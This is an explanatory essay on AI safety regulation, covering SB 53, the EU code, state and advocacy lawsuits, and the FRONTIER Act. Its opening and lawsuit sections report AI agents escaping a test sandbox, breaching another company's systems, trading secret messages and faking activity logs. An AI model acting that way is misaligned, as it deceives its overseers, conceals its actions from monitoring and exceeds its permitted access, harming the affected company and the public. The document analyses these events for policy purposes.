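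The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is a little too generous to OpenAI, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could reasonably have asked for a report.

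The EU's code is better suited to such a case because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, whether or not anyone is injured. A company could still argue that an unreleased model doesn't count. A law meant to prevent catastrophes should also require companies to report near misses, because regulators can't do much to prevent catastrophes if they only hear about them afterward.

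### Suing over the promise itself

The lawsuits over the breach rely mainly on older laws. On September 29 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI knowingly caused its agents to enter another company's computers, or was wilfully blind to it. It wants an injunction and says the breach forced it to divert its own work and resources. OpenAI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because California banned that defence in 2025. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), also under the Unfair Competition Law.

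The most important case is the state's own suit against OpenAI, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its monitoring and secure test environments, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bonta's suit does single out OpenAI, but that doesn't answer the allegations, which no court has yet tested.

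If Bonta wins, a voluntary commitment will be enforceable in California whenever a company makes it publicly and misleads people about keeping it. Digital rights already has a precedent. No American law required Facebook to let users keep their posts private, but Facebook told them they could. The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving them, settled in 2011, and in 2019 fined the company $5 billion for violating the settlement. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and far more than GNI or any scorecard has cost a company.

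Lawsuits can also obtain evidence that is off limits to invited evaluators. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company had handled the breach. A prosecutor doesn't have to accept such terms. But Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, so he will probably need a judge's help to get more.

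### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). An early version of SB 53 also required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law requires only that developers describe how they use outside assessors.

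The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Overriding state laws could be worthwhile if the federal law required real audits. But if the audits were dropped in Congress, as they were from SB 53 in the California legislature, the law could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

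Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### From the Guiding Principles to an EU directive

Human rights law offers a clear example of a voluntary standard becoming binding. The UN endorsed its Guiding Principles in 2011. In 2017, France required its largest companies to carry out human rights due diligence. In 2024, 13 years after the UN endorsement, the EU adopted a directive that drew openly on the Guiding Principles. As adopted, it would have required thousands of large companies to look for and reduce harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains.

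The EU began to narrow the directive almost at once. Companies complained about paperwork, and governments worried about competing with the United States and China. Under the changes the EU completed in early 2026, the directive covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. The EU also dropped a common rule that would have let victims sue, and companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

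Even the original directive would have done little for many victims of technology companies, because it covered suppliers much more fully than customers' use of products. SB 53 came two years after the first AI commitments, so AI promises are becoming law much faster. But legislators can weaken an AI law just as quickly if its costs are obvious and the disaster it is meant to prevent hasn't happened.

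### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary standards say that they make later legislation easier, and SB 53 is good evidence for this. According to its findings, the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. The legislature then made the practice compulsory. Requiring something that several companies already do is much easier than inventing a duty without knowing whether anyone can perform it.

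The same process can keep the law weak. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law he signed a year later mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final RAISE Act dropped it. Voluntary commitments seem to have influenced the content of these laws more than their timing.

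Critics say that voluntary standards delay law, because companies can point to them and ask legislators to wait. In the clearest example, France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers of the most general AI models should follow codes of conduct in place of binding rules. The European Parliament refused, and the EU's AI Act ended up with both binding duties and a code.

The digital-rights record suggests that voluntary commitments may delay legislation. The Global Online Freedom Act, a bill first introduced in 2006, would have restricted how American companies cooperated with foreign censors and police. A later version would have exempted members of bodies like GNI from its reporting rules. Congress never passed any version, and eighteen years after GNI began, no general American law requires what its members promise. But Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law either,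 and GNI probably had little to do with that, so Congress might not have acted even without GNI.

The veto of SB 1047 certainly delayed state AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have moved it forward by about two years. But the bill's opponents mainly argued that the dangers were hypothetical, that the federal government should deal with them, or that the bill covered the wrong models, so voluntary commitments were at most a minor reason for the delay.

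The same few companies made the same promises to everyone, but California and the EU legislated and Congress did not. The promises alone therefore can't explain why Congress hasn't acted.

### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write weaker frameworks and puts few limits on how weak they can be. A developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company with strict rules could be fined for a lapse that would be legal at a company with lax ones.

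The timing of the companies' retreats only partly fits this objection. Google and OpenAI weakened their commitments months before SB 53 passed. Anthropic weakened its commitments a month after the law took effect, but it blamed competition, and it had publicly supported the bill. The fine is also too small to explain much. If a company made 20 precise promises and had a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, it would expect to pay at most $1 million in fines that year.

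Deception lawsuits deter companies from making promises more strongly. After the Federal Trade Commission began to hold companies to their privacy policies, many companies wrote policies broad enough to permit almost anything. If California wins its case, OpenAI's lawyers will presumably review its blog posts about monitoring more closely. Some of that caution would be healthy, because a false assurance is worse than none, but companies could also stop publishing the detailed statements that outsiders now use to check their conduct.

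Lawmakers can prevent most of this by deciding what a framework must contain. The EU's code partly does this by listing steps that every signatory's framework must include, and the Commission can judge whether a company's version is good enough. SB 53 at least prevents a company from leaving out a subject altogether. It also gives a company 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new text and a justification. But this appears to let a developer relax a safeguard, release a model the next day, and explain the change a month later. Requiring the explanation 30 days before the change would be a small burden on an honest company and would give outsiders time to object.
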